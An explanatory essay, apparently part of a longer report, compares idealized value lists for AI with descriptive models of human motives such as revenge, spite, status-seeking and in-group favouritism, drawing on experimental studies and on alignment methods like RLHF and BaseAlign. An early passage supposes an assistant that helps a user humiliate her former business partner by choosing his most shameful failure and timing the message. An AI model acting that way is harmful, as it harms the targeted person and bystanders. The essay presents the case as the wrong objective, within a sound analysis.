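# Idealized value lists and descriptive models of what people actually value

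## What it means to model a motive, and what it means to act on it

An AI system that works on people's behalf needs some account of what people value. Its designers can write an idealized value list, a set of values that people endorse or ought to endorse, such as honesty and kindness. Or they can fit a descriptive model, which represents what moves people, whether or not they approve of it. People often act out of revenge, status-seeking, in-group favouritism and spite but seldom name these among their values, so these motives will appear in a descriptive model but generally not in an idealized list.

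Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant for help with a message to her former business partner. They ran a catering firm together for six years. He left in the spring, took their largest client with him and still owes her money. She wants the message to humiliate him, and she wants to copy in the client.

An assistant with no concept of revenge will treat this as an angry attempt to collect a debt and draft a firm request for payment. When she rejects the draft as too soft, the assistant will be unable to explain why she turned down the version most likely to get her money back. It will also misjudge the partner. A man shamed in front of a client may retaliate even when doing so harms his own interests, and a system that expects people to pursue only money or a quiet life will not warn her about that. It also won't notice anything odd if she drops the word "humiliate" and asks for a neutral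 timeline of his past business failures, addressed to the client.

An assistant that helps her take revenge understands her motive correctly and then acts on it. It picks the failure he is most ashamed of and times the message for the week his new contract comes up for renewal. This harms him and, to some extent, the client. It quite possibly harms her too, if he sues or if she rereads the message a month later and regrets sending it.

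So the first assistant predicts badly, while the second predicts well but pursues the wrong goal. These faults are in different parts of a system, and fixing one does not fix the other.

### Four motives and their respectable relatives

Each of the four motives resembles another that most people would readily admit to, and the two often produce the same behaviour. The definitions therefore have to distinguish them by what a person would still want if the circumstances changed.

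*Revenge* is harming someone because they harmed you, even when you gain nothing further by it. *Revenge among Parents Who Have Broken up Their Relationship* adopts Jackson, Choi and Gelfand's definition, which adds that the avenger must see the injury as an injustice and think that the other person did not cause it by accident. If the caterer learned that the client had left of its own accord, that part of her grievance would no longer have a target. Deterrence, a more respectable motive, is harming someone to teach a lesson. Ordinary punishment both returns harm and teaches a lesson, so watching someone punish does not reveal which they wanted.

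Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, found a way to pull them apart. In their game a player hands money to a trustee, who sends back half of the enlarged sum, a quarter of it or nothing. The player can then pay to cut the trustee's earnings. In some rounds the trustee learns of the punishment and in others he never will, and a lesson that nobody receives cannot deter. In a further set of rounds a computer chose how much to send back, so there was no wrongdoer to avenge oneself on. Each motive predicts a different pattern:

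| Motive | Trustee chose, and learns of the punishment | Trustee chose, and never learns | Computer chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Punish unfair returns more | No difference | No difference |
| Revenge | Punish unfair returns more | Punish unfair returns more | No difference |
| Spite, or dislike of inequality | Punish unfair returns more | Punish unfair returns more | Punish unfair returns more |

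Crockett and colleagues call the motive in the middle row retribution, and they found that people did pay for it. But their test is limited in the caterer's case, because humiliation works only if the victim knows about it. Her wish would not show up in the secret rounds, even though it has little to do with teaching him anything. Crockett and colleagues allow that some of the extra punishment in the open rounds may also be retributive, meant to wound.

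The bottom row of the table groups *spite* with a sense of unfairness, so a separate test is needed to tell them apart. Spite is wanting another person to be worse off, even at a cost to oneself. In *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024) distinguish spite, where harm is the end in itself, from punishment, where harm is a means of changing what the target does next. By that definition, revenge would count as a kind of spite, but the two words are more useful if only revenge requires an earlier injury. In *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, Everett, Faber and Crockett (2015) set out the economists' version of a sense of unfairness, which is a dislike of unequal outcomes. That dislike ends once the outcomes are equal.

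A numerical example shows how spite differs from minding only being behind. Let *x* be my points and *y* yours. A spiteful person values the outcome at *x* + *wy*, where *w* is negative. A person who minds only being behind values it at *x* − *a*(*y* − *x*) when you have more points, and at *x* otherwise. Suppose I can give up one point to destroy three of yours, as in Watson and colleagues' game, and that *w* is −0.5 and *a* is 0.6.

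- I have 10 and you have 16. The spiteful person goes from 2 to 2.5 by paying, and the person who minds being behind goes from 6.4 to 6.6. Both pay.
- I have 10 and you have 6. The spiteful person goes from 7 to 7.5 and pays again. The other would fall from 10 to 9, and keeps the point.

Spite is thus clearest in people who are already ahead. Researchers do not always separate it from a dislike of being behind. Watson and colleagues illustrate spite with capuchin monkeys that cut off a partner's food whenever the partner had more, however the partner got it, but a dislike of being behind would explain that equally well. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, describe a desire "to equalise or elevate" one's payoff relative to the target, which combines the two motives.

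*Status-seeking* is wanting to rank above others in esteem or power. A related but more respectable motive is wanting to do well and have other people think well of you. *Striving for superiority* (Anderson and Hildreth, 2016) defines status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that others give a person. It distinguishes an "individualist" orientation, which is wanting a high level of respect and caring little how much others get, from a "competitive" one, which is wanting more than others get. One of its survey questions asks people to choose between having a status of 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 while everyone else averages 6, and having a status of 4.5 while everyone else averages 4. Anyone who only wants to do well takes the 5, while anyone who takes the 4.5 gives up some respect to rank above the others.

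Anderson and Hildreth turn such choices into an index that runs from 0, where only one's own level matters, to 1, where only the comparison with others matters. Someone who found these two options equally good would score about 0.26, so anyone who prefers the second scores higher. The corresponding question for the caterer is whether she could be content if both her firm and his flourished.

*In-group favouritism* is treating members of one's own group better because they are members. Loyalty looks much the same to an observer. The working definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Loyalty* is a practical disposition to persist in an attachment that one values for its own sake, at some potential cost. People can show favouritism without such an attachment. In experiments reviewed by Everett and colleagues, people favoured strangers whom the experimenter had assigned to the same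 artificial group minutes earlier. If the client sides with the partner because they built a business together, that may be loyalty, but siding with him because both men come from the same town is favouritism.

Loyalty also need not harm outsiders, since a parent can be devoted to her own children without disparaging anyone else's. In-group favouritism may or may not involve a wish to harm outsiders, and Everett and colleagues describe a game that helps distinguish the two cases. Players can put money into a pool that helps their own group and leaves the other group alone, or into a pool that helps their own group and takes from the other. Contributions to the second pool indicate a wish to harm the outsiders, or at least to beat them. People also sometimes favour their own group merely because they expect its members to return the favour. That expectation is a belief about how others will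 behave, and a single piece of news can change it. The same news would not change a preference for one's own group.

### What people do, what they claim and what they endorse

A normative account describes how people should act or what they should value, and a descriptive account describes what they actually do and value. For the caterer, a normative account might recommend a calm letter and a mediator, while a descriptive one would estimate how likely she is to send the angry version tonight.

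"Normative" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) uses the word both for behaviour that people approve of and for the solutions of game theory, in which each player makes the best reply to what the others are doing. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Game theory therefore prescribes betrayal, though most people would approve of cooperation. An idealized value list is normative in the sense of approval.

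Descriptive models can also differ in whether they rely on stated or revealed preferences. A stated preference is what a person says she wants. The caterer may tell the assistant that the client deserves to know the truth. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from her choices. If she rejects every draft that informs the client without stinging the partner, her choices suggest that she wants to sting the partner. Modern Western thought treats revenge as taboo, according to *Revenge Fantasies After Experiencing Traumatic Events*, which gives her a reason to hide the motive from an assistant and perhaps from herself. Crockett and colleagues found the same gap between stated and revealed preferences in the laboratory, where players paid for retribution but rarely gave it as their reason.

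Revealed preferences also have a weakness, because many different wants can produce the same act. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. An observer who already knows that Ben hates anchovies can work out which it is, so inferring wants from behaviour depends on what the observer assumed beforehand. An observer who assumed that nobody wants revenge would find some kinder explanation for each of the caterer's rejections.

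An endorsed preference is one that the person, on reflection, approves of being moved by. This differs from a well-informed preference. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI should help a man to smoke if he wants to smoke only because he wrongly thinks it harmless. Learning the truth would remove his desire to smoke, but it often doesn't remove a desire for revenge. The caterer may have every fact right and still want her partner humiliated. Whether she endorses that desire then depends on whether she is willing to be a person who acts on it, and she may be. Reflection is not guaranteed to make people kinder, so anyone who relies on endorsement to remove these motives has to account for people who think their motives over and keep them.

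### The human model and the objective

A system that chooses between actions predicts what will follow from each one and ranks the results. The human model is the part that predicts what people will do, feel or say. The objective is the part that ranks outcomes, and so determines what the system tries to bring about. The standard formula scores an action by multiplying each possible outcome's probability, given that action, by the outcome's value, then adding up the results. The human model supplies probabilities, and the objective supplies values.

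Revenge can enter at either place. In an example with invented figures, a system chooses between a harsh letter and a firm one. Payment of the debt is worth 10, and retaliation by the partner is worth −10.

| Where revenge sits | Harsh letter | Firm letter | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In neither part | 60% payment, 10% retaliation: 5 | 50% payment, 10% retaliation: 4 | Harsh |
| In the human model only | 10% payment, 70% retaliation: −6 | 50% payment, 20% retaliation: 3 | Firm |
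| In both | The same −6, plus 12 for his humiliation: 6 | 3 | Harsh |

The system in the top row sends the harsh letter without malice, because it assumes the partner cares only about money and will give in to pressure. The system in the bottom row foresees the retaliation and sends the letter anyway. This example doesn't show which system is best. All three would have sent the harsh letter if the partner were someone who pays under pressure and never retaliates, and whether the 12 belongs in the sum is itself disputed.

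Much work on teaching AI what people value treats the AI's model of a person's values as its goal. De Font-Reaulx writes *V* for a person's values and *V′* for the AI's representation of them, and assumes for his argument that the AI's goal is to maximise *V′*. In inverse reinforcement learning, the leading method of this kind, the system likewise infers from behaviour what a person finds rewarding and then pursues it. If such a system learns that a person wants revenge, it works towards that revenge.

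### How a language model comes to contain both

No engineer writes a human model and an objective into a language model as separate components. Both grow out of training, in two stages.

In the first stage, developers produce a base model by training it to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across an enormous body of text, most of it written by people in every kind of mood. To predict how an angry email between former partners continues, the model has to learn what angry former partners write, including things they later regret. Learning to predict text about feuds and divorces gives the model something like an account of revenge, even though nobody asked it for one.

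In the second stage, developers train the base model further to give responses that people approve of, producing an aligned model. They typically start with examples of good answers. They then collect human judgements about which of two answers is better and adjust the model towards the preferred kind, using methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Shapira and colleagues describe the approved answers as cooperative, fair and socially appropriate.

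They also give the formula for where this second stage leads when developers penalise the model for straying too far from the base model:

π\*(*x*) ∝ π₀(*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*)/β)

Here π₀(*x*) is the probability that the base model gives to a response *x*, *r*(*x*) is the response's approval score, and β is the strength of the penalty. The new probability π\*(*x*) is the old one multiplied by a factor that grows steeply with approval. Suppose the base model would give the caterer a vengeful answer 30 per cent of the time and a measured one 70 per cent of the time, and raters score the measured answer two points higher. The vengeful share falls to about 5 per cent with β at 1, and below 1 per cent with β at 0.5. It stays above zero because the formula can make a response the base model learned less likely but cannot remove it.

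The same formula applies to everything the model produces, including predictions. If a user asks an aligned model what the partner will do when he reads the letter, the answer comes from a system whose training favoured responses that people like. Shapira and colleagues distinguish a model *of* human behaviour from a model *for* human use. So far, developers have mostly made the second kind by altering the first, so a change meant to alter the model's objective can also alter how it models people.

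### Three positions

Advocates of curation hold that an AI should work from an idealized value list that leaves out revenge, status-seeking, in-group favouritism and spite. Developers can curate by omitting such motives from the system's target, training against them or filtering its data. Advocates of a descriptive model hold that an AI should learn what people value from how they behave, and should keep these motives in the account it works from. A third camp would have the AI use the motives to predict what people will do, but give them no weight when it chooses what to bring about.

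## How common revenge, status-seeking, favouritism and spite are, and how often people disown them

All three positions assume that people often act on these motives and seldom approve of them. A system could leave the motives out of its predictions with little loss of accuracy if people rarely acted on them. If people openly approved of them, a list of endorsed values would already include them, leaving little to curate. The assumption holds much better for some of the motives than for others.

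### Revenge

Economists often study revenge with the public-goods game, in which one player can profit from the others' generosity. *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* reports an experiment with 182 men at a German university that used typical payoffs. Four players each start with 20 units and choose how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among them. If everyone gives all 20, each ends up with 32. If one man keeps his 20 while the others give theirs, he ends up with 44 and they get 24 each. The players then learn who gave what, and each can spend some of his own money to reduce another player's.

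*The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* compares experiments by Fehr and Gächter with several others and finds that people frequently pay to punish those who hold back. In some of these experiments the groups changed after every round, so punishers had no reason to expect that they would benefit later if the culprit reformed. In another version the punishment stayed hidden until the last round was over, too late to change anyone's play, and players punished about as much as before.

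This could still be public-spirited behaviour. Economists have called it altruistic punishment because a punisher who reforms a free rider helps whoever meets the free rider next. *Do humans really punish altruistically* tested that interpretation by comparing victims of unfair treatment with witnesses, and found that only the victims punished. The witnesses mostly felt envy of the unfair player's gains and little moral anger. We would expect this difference if the motive were revenge, because only the victims have an injury to repay.

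Most people in a large Norwegian sample also chose not to punish on other people's behalf. In *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, participants could, at no cost to themselves, cut the payoff of whichever of three randomly chosen people had shared the least of 1,000 kroner. Only 367 of 1,060 did so, or about 35 per cent.

Willingness to punish also varies between cultures. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* reports games with 1,762 adults from 15 populations on five continents. Some people in every population would pay to punish, but how much they would pay differed widely. The players stated in advance how they would respond to each possible offer, so they may have misjudged how they would feel. According to *Do humans really punish altruistically*, this kind of misjudgment probably produced some of the earlier evidence for altruistic punishment.

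Fewer people report taking revenge in ordinary life than one would guess from the games. In a Dutch panel survey, LISS Data Archive's *Additional Measurement March 2013*, 424 of the 3,392 adults who answered (12.5 per cent) said they had once taken revenge on someone and could describe it. Crombag, Rassin and Horselenberg (2003), in *On vengeance*, asked 513 young people to recall a recent incident that had made them feel vengeful, and only a minority had acted on the feeling.

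People sometimes refrain from revenge because they lack an opportunity, not because they disapprove of it. *Situational Precursors of Revenge* compared people who had taken revenge with people who had not. The avengers had not suffered worse offences, but they were more likely to have had an opportunity. A laboratory game gives every player a cheap and anonymous opportunity, so its results probably overstate how often people take revenge and are closer to how often they would like to.

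People are much less favourable to revenge when asked about it in general terms. *Feeling Bad About Feeling Good?* (Dyduch-Hazar and Gollwitzer, 2024) cites several interview and survey studies in which most people call revenge morally wrong. Michael McCullough, a psychologist who studies revenge, writes in *What Does Revenge Want?* (2015) that he has never met anybody who wanted more revenge in the world, unless they were the wronged party.

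The exception covers many people, and approval also rises when the question is about a particular wrong. Wang, Law and colleagues (2026) ran two online surveys for *Investigating Relationships Between Moral Foundations and Support for Revenge*. The first, of 299 people, measured general attitudes to revenge, and the second, of 852, measured attitudes to revenge for a sexual assault. All ratings below are on scales from 1 to 7, with a midpoint of 4.

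| What people rated | Average |
|---|---|
| Their own readiness to take revenge ("I don't just get mad, I get even") | 3.22 |
| Punishing offenders in order to get even or make them suffer | 3.84 |
| How justified it was for the victim's friends to attack the perpetrator | 5.23 |
| How justified it was for the victim's friends to expose the perpetrator online | 5.69 |

Many people score above the midpoint even on the two measures whose averages fall below it. If the scores follow a bell curve with the spread that Wang and colleagues report, about one person in five leans towards describing themselves as vengeful, and about 45 per cent lean towards punishing offenders to get even.

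Retribution is also tied to values that people are proud of. When Wang and colleagues controlled for demographics and other moral concerns, people who cared more about fairness accepted retribution more, while those who cared more about preventing harm accepted it less. Wang and colleagues suggest that someone who understands fairness as giving people what they deserve may regard an eye for an eye as fair. A list that includes "fairness" could therefore bring some retribution back in, depending on what its authors mean by the word.

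Observers judge avengers less harshly than the general condemnation of revenge would suggest. Dyduch-Hazar and Gollwitzer gave 986 Polish students a story about someone whose romantic partner had betrayed them. On a scale of moral condemnation from 1 to 7, the students gave victims who took revenge 3.66, which is below the midpoint, and victims who didn't 2.20. They judged avengers more harshly if they enjoyed the revenge than if they felt bad about it. Boyadzhiev, reporting on the Polish research, notes that people judge avengers less harshly in communities that prize honour.

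People rarely endorse revenge as a general principle or describe themselves as vengeful. They are fairly evenly divided on retribution as a form of justice, and they often endorse revenge after a grave wrong.

### Would people give revenge up if they knew how it felt?

Some people may approve of revenge because they expect it to make them feel better. If it actually makes them feel worse, accurate information might lead them to reject it. *The Paradoxical Consequences of Revenge* (Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert, 2008) tested whether people predict these feelings correctly.

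Their first study used 48 students in a public-goods game in which a computer secretly played the other three parts. One simulated player urged everyone to cooperate and then stopped contributing. She earned $5.59 on average, compared with $2.51 for the students. The experimenters let one group of students pay to penalise her, and 14 of the 15 whose results counted did so. A second group never heard that penalties were possible. A third group imagined penalising her and predicted how they would feel.

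The students who could punish a free rider averaged 3.52 on a mood scale from 1 to 7, against 4.79 for those who could not. The forecasters had predicted 4.53. Ten minutes later, the punishers were still thinking about the free rider more than the others were. Yet they all believed they would have felt worse without the chance to punish.

In a second study, 98 students only imagined the game, and they expected punishment to lift their mood from 2.36 to 4.33. A third study, with 75 students, ran the real game again and added people who watched another player punish. Eleven of the 15 students who could punish did so, and that group's mood averaged 3.74, compared with 4.33 for the onlookers and 4.58 for those who never heard of any penalty. Because the 3.74 average includes the four who declined, the study shows the effect of having the choice to punish, and some of the bad mood may have come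 from having to choose.

Later research has mostly found revenge more pleasant than this. *Sweet or Bitter?*, a meta-analysis that Dyduch-Hazar and Kjaervik presented in 2026, combined 98 samples totalling 14,238 people. Overall, revenge correlated with positive feelings (r = 0.19) and had no reliable link with negative ones. The pleasure was greatest during the act and faded afterwards. Revenge was linked to negative feelings only in studies that were not preregistered.

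A correlation of 0.19 is small and accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in how people feel. Mixed feelings are probably common. WashU's *Make no mistake, revenge is (bitter)sweet, study confirms* describes research in which people who read passages about revenge were in a worse mood overall but also felt some pleasure. In Crombag and colleagues' sample, most people who had acted on their vengeful feelings said that it felt good, although those feelings seem to have faded no faster than other people's.

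This leaves the argument from disappointment rather weak. A catering partner who expects her humiliating email to bring lasting peace is probably wrong. But if she also expects to enjoy sending it, she may well be right, and correcting her forecast of lasting peace would give her little reason to stop.

### Spite

Spite is harder to study because the harm must not be a response to anything. Researchers try to arrange this with money-burning games. In one of the first, run in 2001, Zizzo and Oswald let players pay to destroy other players' winnings, at prices of up to a quarter of the amount destroyed. A majority of the players destroyed some. But the experimenters had first given certain players an unfair advantage, and many of the burners seemed to care about whether the others deserved their money, so some of the burning was closer to protest than to spite.

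The joy-of-destruction game removes unfairness as a motive for harming the other player. In the version that Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes, two players who have not wronged each other start with $10 each, and each can pay $1 to destroy $5 of the other's money. When Abbink and Sadrieh introduced the game in 2009, players who could destroy money secretly, without fear of retaliation, did so in almost 40 per cent of decisions.

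Even here, burning does not always come from spite. Suppose someone minds only being behind, and each dollar she is behind counts as a loss of 0.6, the figure used earlier. If she expects her partner to leave her money alone, she won't burn, because burning would take her from $10 to $9. If she expects him to burn, doing nothing would leave her with $5 against his $9, which is worth 2.6 to her, while burning would leave them both with $4, which is worth 4. She therefore burns, although she has no wish to harm him for its own sake. The rate of burning thus overstates the rate of spite when people expect their partners to burn.

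Such expectations might also explain part of the variation between places. The Edge essay reports a study of pastoralists in southern Namibia by Sebastian Prediger and colleagues, in which about 40 per cent of people from poor rangeland destroyed their partner's money, compared with about 23 per cent from better land. The essay concludes that scarcity and competition lead to spite. That may be right, but people who compete for scarce grazing may also have learned to expect hostility.

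The same essay gives a grimmer example, the murder of elderly women as witches in rural Tanzania, and reports that the number of murders doubles when the crops fail. These killings don't fit the definition of spite very well. The relatives who kill the women blame them for the crop failure, which is closer to revenge, and also have one fewer person to feed, which is material gain.

Better evidence comes from antisocial punishment, which *Justine Effect* (Kuběna, Houdek and colleagues, 2014) defines as punishing the members of a group who contribute the most. Generous players keep less for themselves, so a stingy player who punishes one is usually already ahead, and a dislike of being behind can't explain the punishment.

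In 2008, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter compared this habit in 16 cities by having 1,120 students play the same public-goods game. Players in Boston seldom punished generous contributors, while those in Athens and Muscat punished them about as heavily as they punished free riders. Antisocial punishment was more common in places with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. Some of it was probably revenge, since free riders who lost money to an anonymous punisher could guess that generous players were responsible and hit back at them. The results vary too much between cities to give a single human rate of spite.

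These games also involve small sums, and a player who burns a stranger's $5 may never do anything comparable at work or at home. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* reviews spite in humans and concludes that a general desire to impose large costs on other people, whatever they have done, is rare. It finds vengefulness everywhere, and considers a wish to seriously harm outsiders more common than general spite.

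Nobody seems to have measured how many people approve of spite. The standard value questionnaires don't offer it as an option, presumably because no one was expected to choose it. That expectation is reasonable, because people who defend a spiteful act usually say that the victim deserved it, which makes the act retribution. The claim that people rarely endorse a motive is safer for spite than for revenge, status-seeking or favouritism, but the claim that they widely act on it is less safe, because how often people act spitefully depends so much on the place and the stakes.

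### Status-seeking

Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) reviewed evidence from several branches of psychology and concluded that the desire for status is a fundamental human motive. People in very different cultures watch their standing closely and work to improve it, and their well-being suffers when others do not respect them. But some of this evidence concerns the wish for respect in itself, so the review establishes less about competitive status-seeking than its conclusion might suggest.

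Choices about relative position show competitive motives more directly. In 1998 Solnick and Hemenway surveyed 257 students and staff at Harvard's school of public health. One question asked them to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In the first, the respondent earns $50,000 and other people earn $25,000. In the second, the respondent earns $100,000 and others earn $200,000. About half chose the first world, giving up half their income to be ahead. Respondents were much less competitive about holidays, and most preferred a longer holiday even if everyone else's was longer still.

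The question was hypothetical, and respondents could prefer the first world for reasons other than vanity. Someone who earns more than the neighbours can outbid them for a house near a good school, and may want the higher rank for that reason. But respondents cared about rank in some things and not in others, which suggests that they were not simply choosing the larger number or the higher rank out of habit.

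People near the bottom care about rank too. The Edge essay describes "last-place aversion", which Ilyana Kuziemko and colleagues found in laboratory games and in political attitudes. People with incomes just above the bottom tend to oppose redistribution that would benefit them, because it might let the people below catch up or overtake them. A system that modelled these voters as wanting only money would mispredict their votes.

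Few people name status as something they live by. The best evidence comes from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's value surveys, which ask people to rate values as guiding principles in their lives. His theory also supplies some proposed targets for AI. In 2001 Schwartz and Bardi compared the results for teachers in 56 nations, students in 54, and representative or nearly representative samples in 13. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) consistently ranked as the most important of ten values. Power was among the least important, along with tradition and stimulation.

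Schwartz defines power as social status and prestige, together with control over people and resources. This is close to status-seeking as defined here, and people around the world rank it near the bottom of their values. They rank achievement, which includes ambition, in the middle. Schwartz defines achievement as showing competence by the standards of one's society. Being seen as good at something is hard to separate from being seen as better at it than other people, so someone who wants to outrank her colleagues can truthfully say that she wants to excel.

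It is reasonably accurate, then, to say that status-seeking is common and often disowned. Many people will give up something they want in order to rank higher, but few describe rank as a guiding principle. People do approve of ambition, which often leads to the same conduct.

### In-group favouritism

The minimal-group experiments described earlier showed that people favour strangers who share nothing with them but an arbitrary label. A 2014 meta-analysis by Balliet, Wu and De Dreu combined 212 estimates from experiments in which people chose whether to cooperate with members of their own group or with others. People cooperated more with their own group, by an average of about a third of a standard deviation.

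If the scores follow a bell curve, a difference of that size means that a randomly chosen decision about an insider is more cooperative than one about an outsider roughly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference. The bias scarcely matters in a single decision, but it adds up over the thousands that a hiring committee or lending office makes.

Balliet and colleagues also found that people treated outsiders much as they treated strangers whose group they did not know, so the difference came from extra kindness to insiders rather than hostility to outsiders. The favouritism was stronger when both players knew they belonged to the same group, which suggests that some of it comes from expecting insiders to return the favour.

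Hostility is easier to find when groups are in conflict. In Dyduch-Hazar and Kjaervik's meta-analysis, revenge against another group brought more pleasure than revenge against an individual. The Center on Long-Term Risk links hostility to outsiders with historical genocides and war crimes. The mild favouritism people show in laboratory studies does not reliably predict how they would act in a civil war.

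How far people endorse favouritism depends on the size of the group. Benevolence is one of the top values in Schwartz and Bardi's surveys, and Schwartz defines it as concern for the welfare of the people one is in frequent personal contact with. People also rate universalism highly, which covers everybody else. So people openly give a special place to their own circle, and most would think worse of a father who didn't put his family first.

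Support for loyalty to larger groups is weaker. Wang and colleagues also measured their first sample's moral concerns on a scale from 1 to 6. Preventing harm averaged 4.57 and fairness 4.44, while loyalty to one's group averaged 3.30, slightly below the midpoint and the lowest of the five concerns. If the scores again follow a bell curve, about two in five people scored above the midpoint. People who valued loyalty more also tended to accept retribution more.

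Patriotism is the clearest case of openly approved favouritism. Governments teach it in schools and honour those who die for it, and a politician who admits to caring more about fellow citizens than about foreigners risks very little. Most people would deny having the same preference when judging a job application or a court case, and many countries forbid it there. The description "rarely endorsed" is accurate for favouritism where people think a decision ought to be impartial, but not in families or national politics.

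### How far people hide these motives

Most of the evidence on approval is self-reported, and people like to look good. The money-burning games give an idea of how much this affects what they do. In some of Abbink and Sadrieh's games, a computer also destroyed money at random, so victims could not tell whether their partner was responsible. Players burned money far less often without that cover. The cover protected them from both retaliation and shame, so the comparison can't separate the two.

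Surveys of conduct have the same problem. The Dutch question used the word "revenge", which people may be reluctant to apply to their own behaviour. Someone who stopped inviting a disloyal friend to dinner might call it setting boundaries, and so not be counted in the 12.5 per cent. The true share is probably higher, though nobody can say by how much.

Eder, Krishna and Mitschke (2021), in *Sweet Revenge Feels Less Bitter*, studied how revenge feels without asking people directly. They had participants punish someone with unpleasant noise, then inferred the participants' feelings from how pleasant they found unfamiliar Chinese characters shown soon afterwards. People who wanted revenge reacted more positively after punishing someone who had provoked them than after punishing someone who had not. In a summary of the research, Warren says that punishing anyone generally feels bad and that the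 pleasure of revenge offsets only part of this. He also says some researchers doubt that the measure is as free of conscious control as its users assume. Still, the result makes it less likely that people only say revenge is pleasant to seem tough.

In a second experiment, Dyduch-Hazar and Gollwitzer asked 310 Polish students to imagine taking revenge and showing either pleasure or displeasure about it. Those who imagined showing pleasure expected other people to think them more competent and no less moral, but the first experiment had found that observers judge people who show such pleasure more harshly. People who don't foresee this disapproval have little reason to hide a desire for revenge, and in some company they may even exaggerate it.

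Teachers in dozens of countries may rate power low in value surveys because they care little about it, or because they know a decent person is supposed to rate it low. In the second case, their answers are a better guide to what they think people should admit to than to what motivates them. Endorsement requires that they would give the same answer to themselves after thinking it over, and the surveys can't show how many would.

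Reflection seems to change how people feel about revenge. Dyduch-Hazar and Gollwitzer cite an experiment in which people read about a victim seeking revenge. Participants distracted by another task felt more positive about the revenge than those who had time to weigh the pros and cons.

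## The case for a curated list of values

Advocates of a curated list argue that if people disown a motive when they reflect on it, an AI that works for them should not pursue it, no matter how often they act on it. But to train a system on a sentence such as "be kind, and don't help anyone get even", a developer needs some way to score each reply against it.

### Turning ten values into ten numbers

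Researchers who want such a score often borrow the ten basic values of Shalom Schwartz, whose surveys came up in the discussion of status. Schwartz defines each value by the goal it serves and arranges the ten in a circle, so that neighbouring values serve compatible goals and opposite values tend to conflict. Power and achievement are neighbours because both concern social esteem. Benevolence and universalism, which concern other people's welfare, lie opposite them. Self-direction and stimulation, which favour independence and novelty, lie opposite security, conformity and tradition.

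The theory describes what people value. It includes power among its ten values because people pursue it, although they rank it last according to Macmillan's *Ten Cross-cultural Values, Ranked by Importance*. To turn the theory into an idealized list, someone has to decide which of the ten values an AI should promote.

BaseAlign, a training method that Yao and colleagues published in 2024, records those decisions as numbers. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, explain how it works and extend it. A target gives each value a number from −1 to 1. A second language model, the evaluator, reads each reply and scores it on the same scale, with 1 for strong support of the value and −1 for strong opposition. The distance between a reply and the target is the sum of the gaps over all ten values:

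*d* = |*t*₁ − *s*₁| + |*t*₂ − *s*₂| + … + |*t*₁₀ − *s*₁₀|

Here *t* is the target for a value and *s* is the reply's score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the system so that its replies score closer to the target on average.

Yao and colleagues set their target by hand. Ye and colleagues derived another target from about 16,000 pairs of replies in which people had marked the reply they preferred.

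| Value | Goal | Hand-set target | Target from preference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | 0 | 0 |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | 0 | −0.1 |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | 0 | 1 |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | 1 | 0 |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | 0 | 0 |
| Security | Safety and stability | 1 | 1 |
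| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking norms | 1 | 1 |
| Tradition | Respect for custom and religion | 0 | 0.1 |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to one | 1 | 1 |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | 1 | 1 |

A target of 0 for power means the system should neither seek power nor avoid it. Replies can miss the target in either direction, so one that urges the user to dominate the office can be as far off as one that lectures him on the pointlessness of rank. A developer who wanted the system to discourage status-seeking would have to set the target below 0.

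Giving power a target of 0 also differs from leaving it off the list. If power were missing, the evaluator would not score it, and a reply could promote it without penalty. Revenge and spite are not scored because neither is among Schwartz's ten values, so BaseAlign can penalise a vengeful reply only through its scores on other values, such as benevolence.

The original version of BaseAlign also ignored any value on which a reply scored between −0.3 and 0.3, so it penalized neither a mild appeal to rank nor a lack of kindness. Ye and colleagues dropped this rule and got better results.

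### Two replies to an ambitious man

Suppose a man asks for help getting promoted and adds that his real aim is to outrank a colleague he has competed with for years. Reply A helps him present his results to his manager and doesn't mention the colleague. Reply B gives the same help but adds advice on making the colleague look weak in meetings. The scores below are invented, and they omit the other seven values because both replies score the same on them.

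| Reply | Achievement | Power | Benevolence | Distance from hand-set target | Distance from preference-data target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.9 | 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.6 = 1.5 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.2 + 0.9 + 1.4 = 2.5 | 0.8 + 0.9 + 1.4 = 3.1 |

Reply A scores 1.6 points higher under both targets, so training towards either would discourage the advice about undermining the colleague. It would not stop the system from serving the man's wish to outrank the colleague. Reply A also serves that wish, because the man will outrank the colleague if he gets the promotion.

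The two targets give different results for a third reply, a kind reminder that there is more to life than promotion. Suppose it scores 0 on achievement, 0 on power and 0.4 on benevolence, with the other seven values again unchanged. Its distance from the hand-set target is 1.6, so reply A is still the best. Its distance from the preference-data target is 0.6, which makes it the best of the three even though it doesn't help the man get promoted.

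That result looks perverse, but the preference-data target seems to have done little harm in practice. Ye and colleagues trained a model towards it that scored 2.13 for helpfulness, compared with 2.15 for Yao and colleagues' model, which was trained towards the hand-set target. Ye and colleagues' model also did somewhat better on harmlessness. But they also used a different evaluator, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the target.

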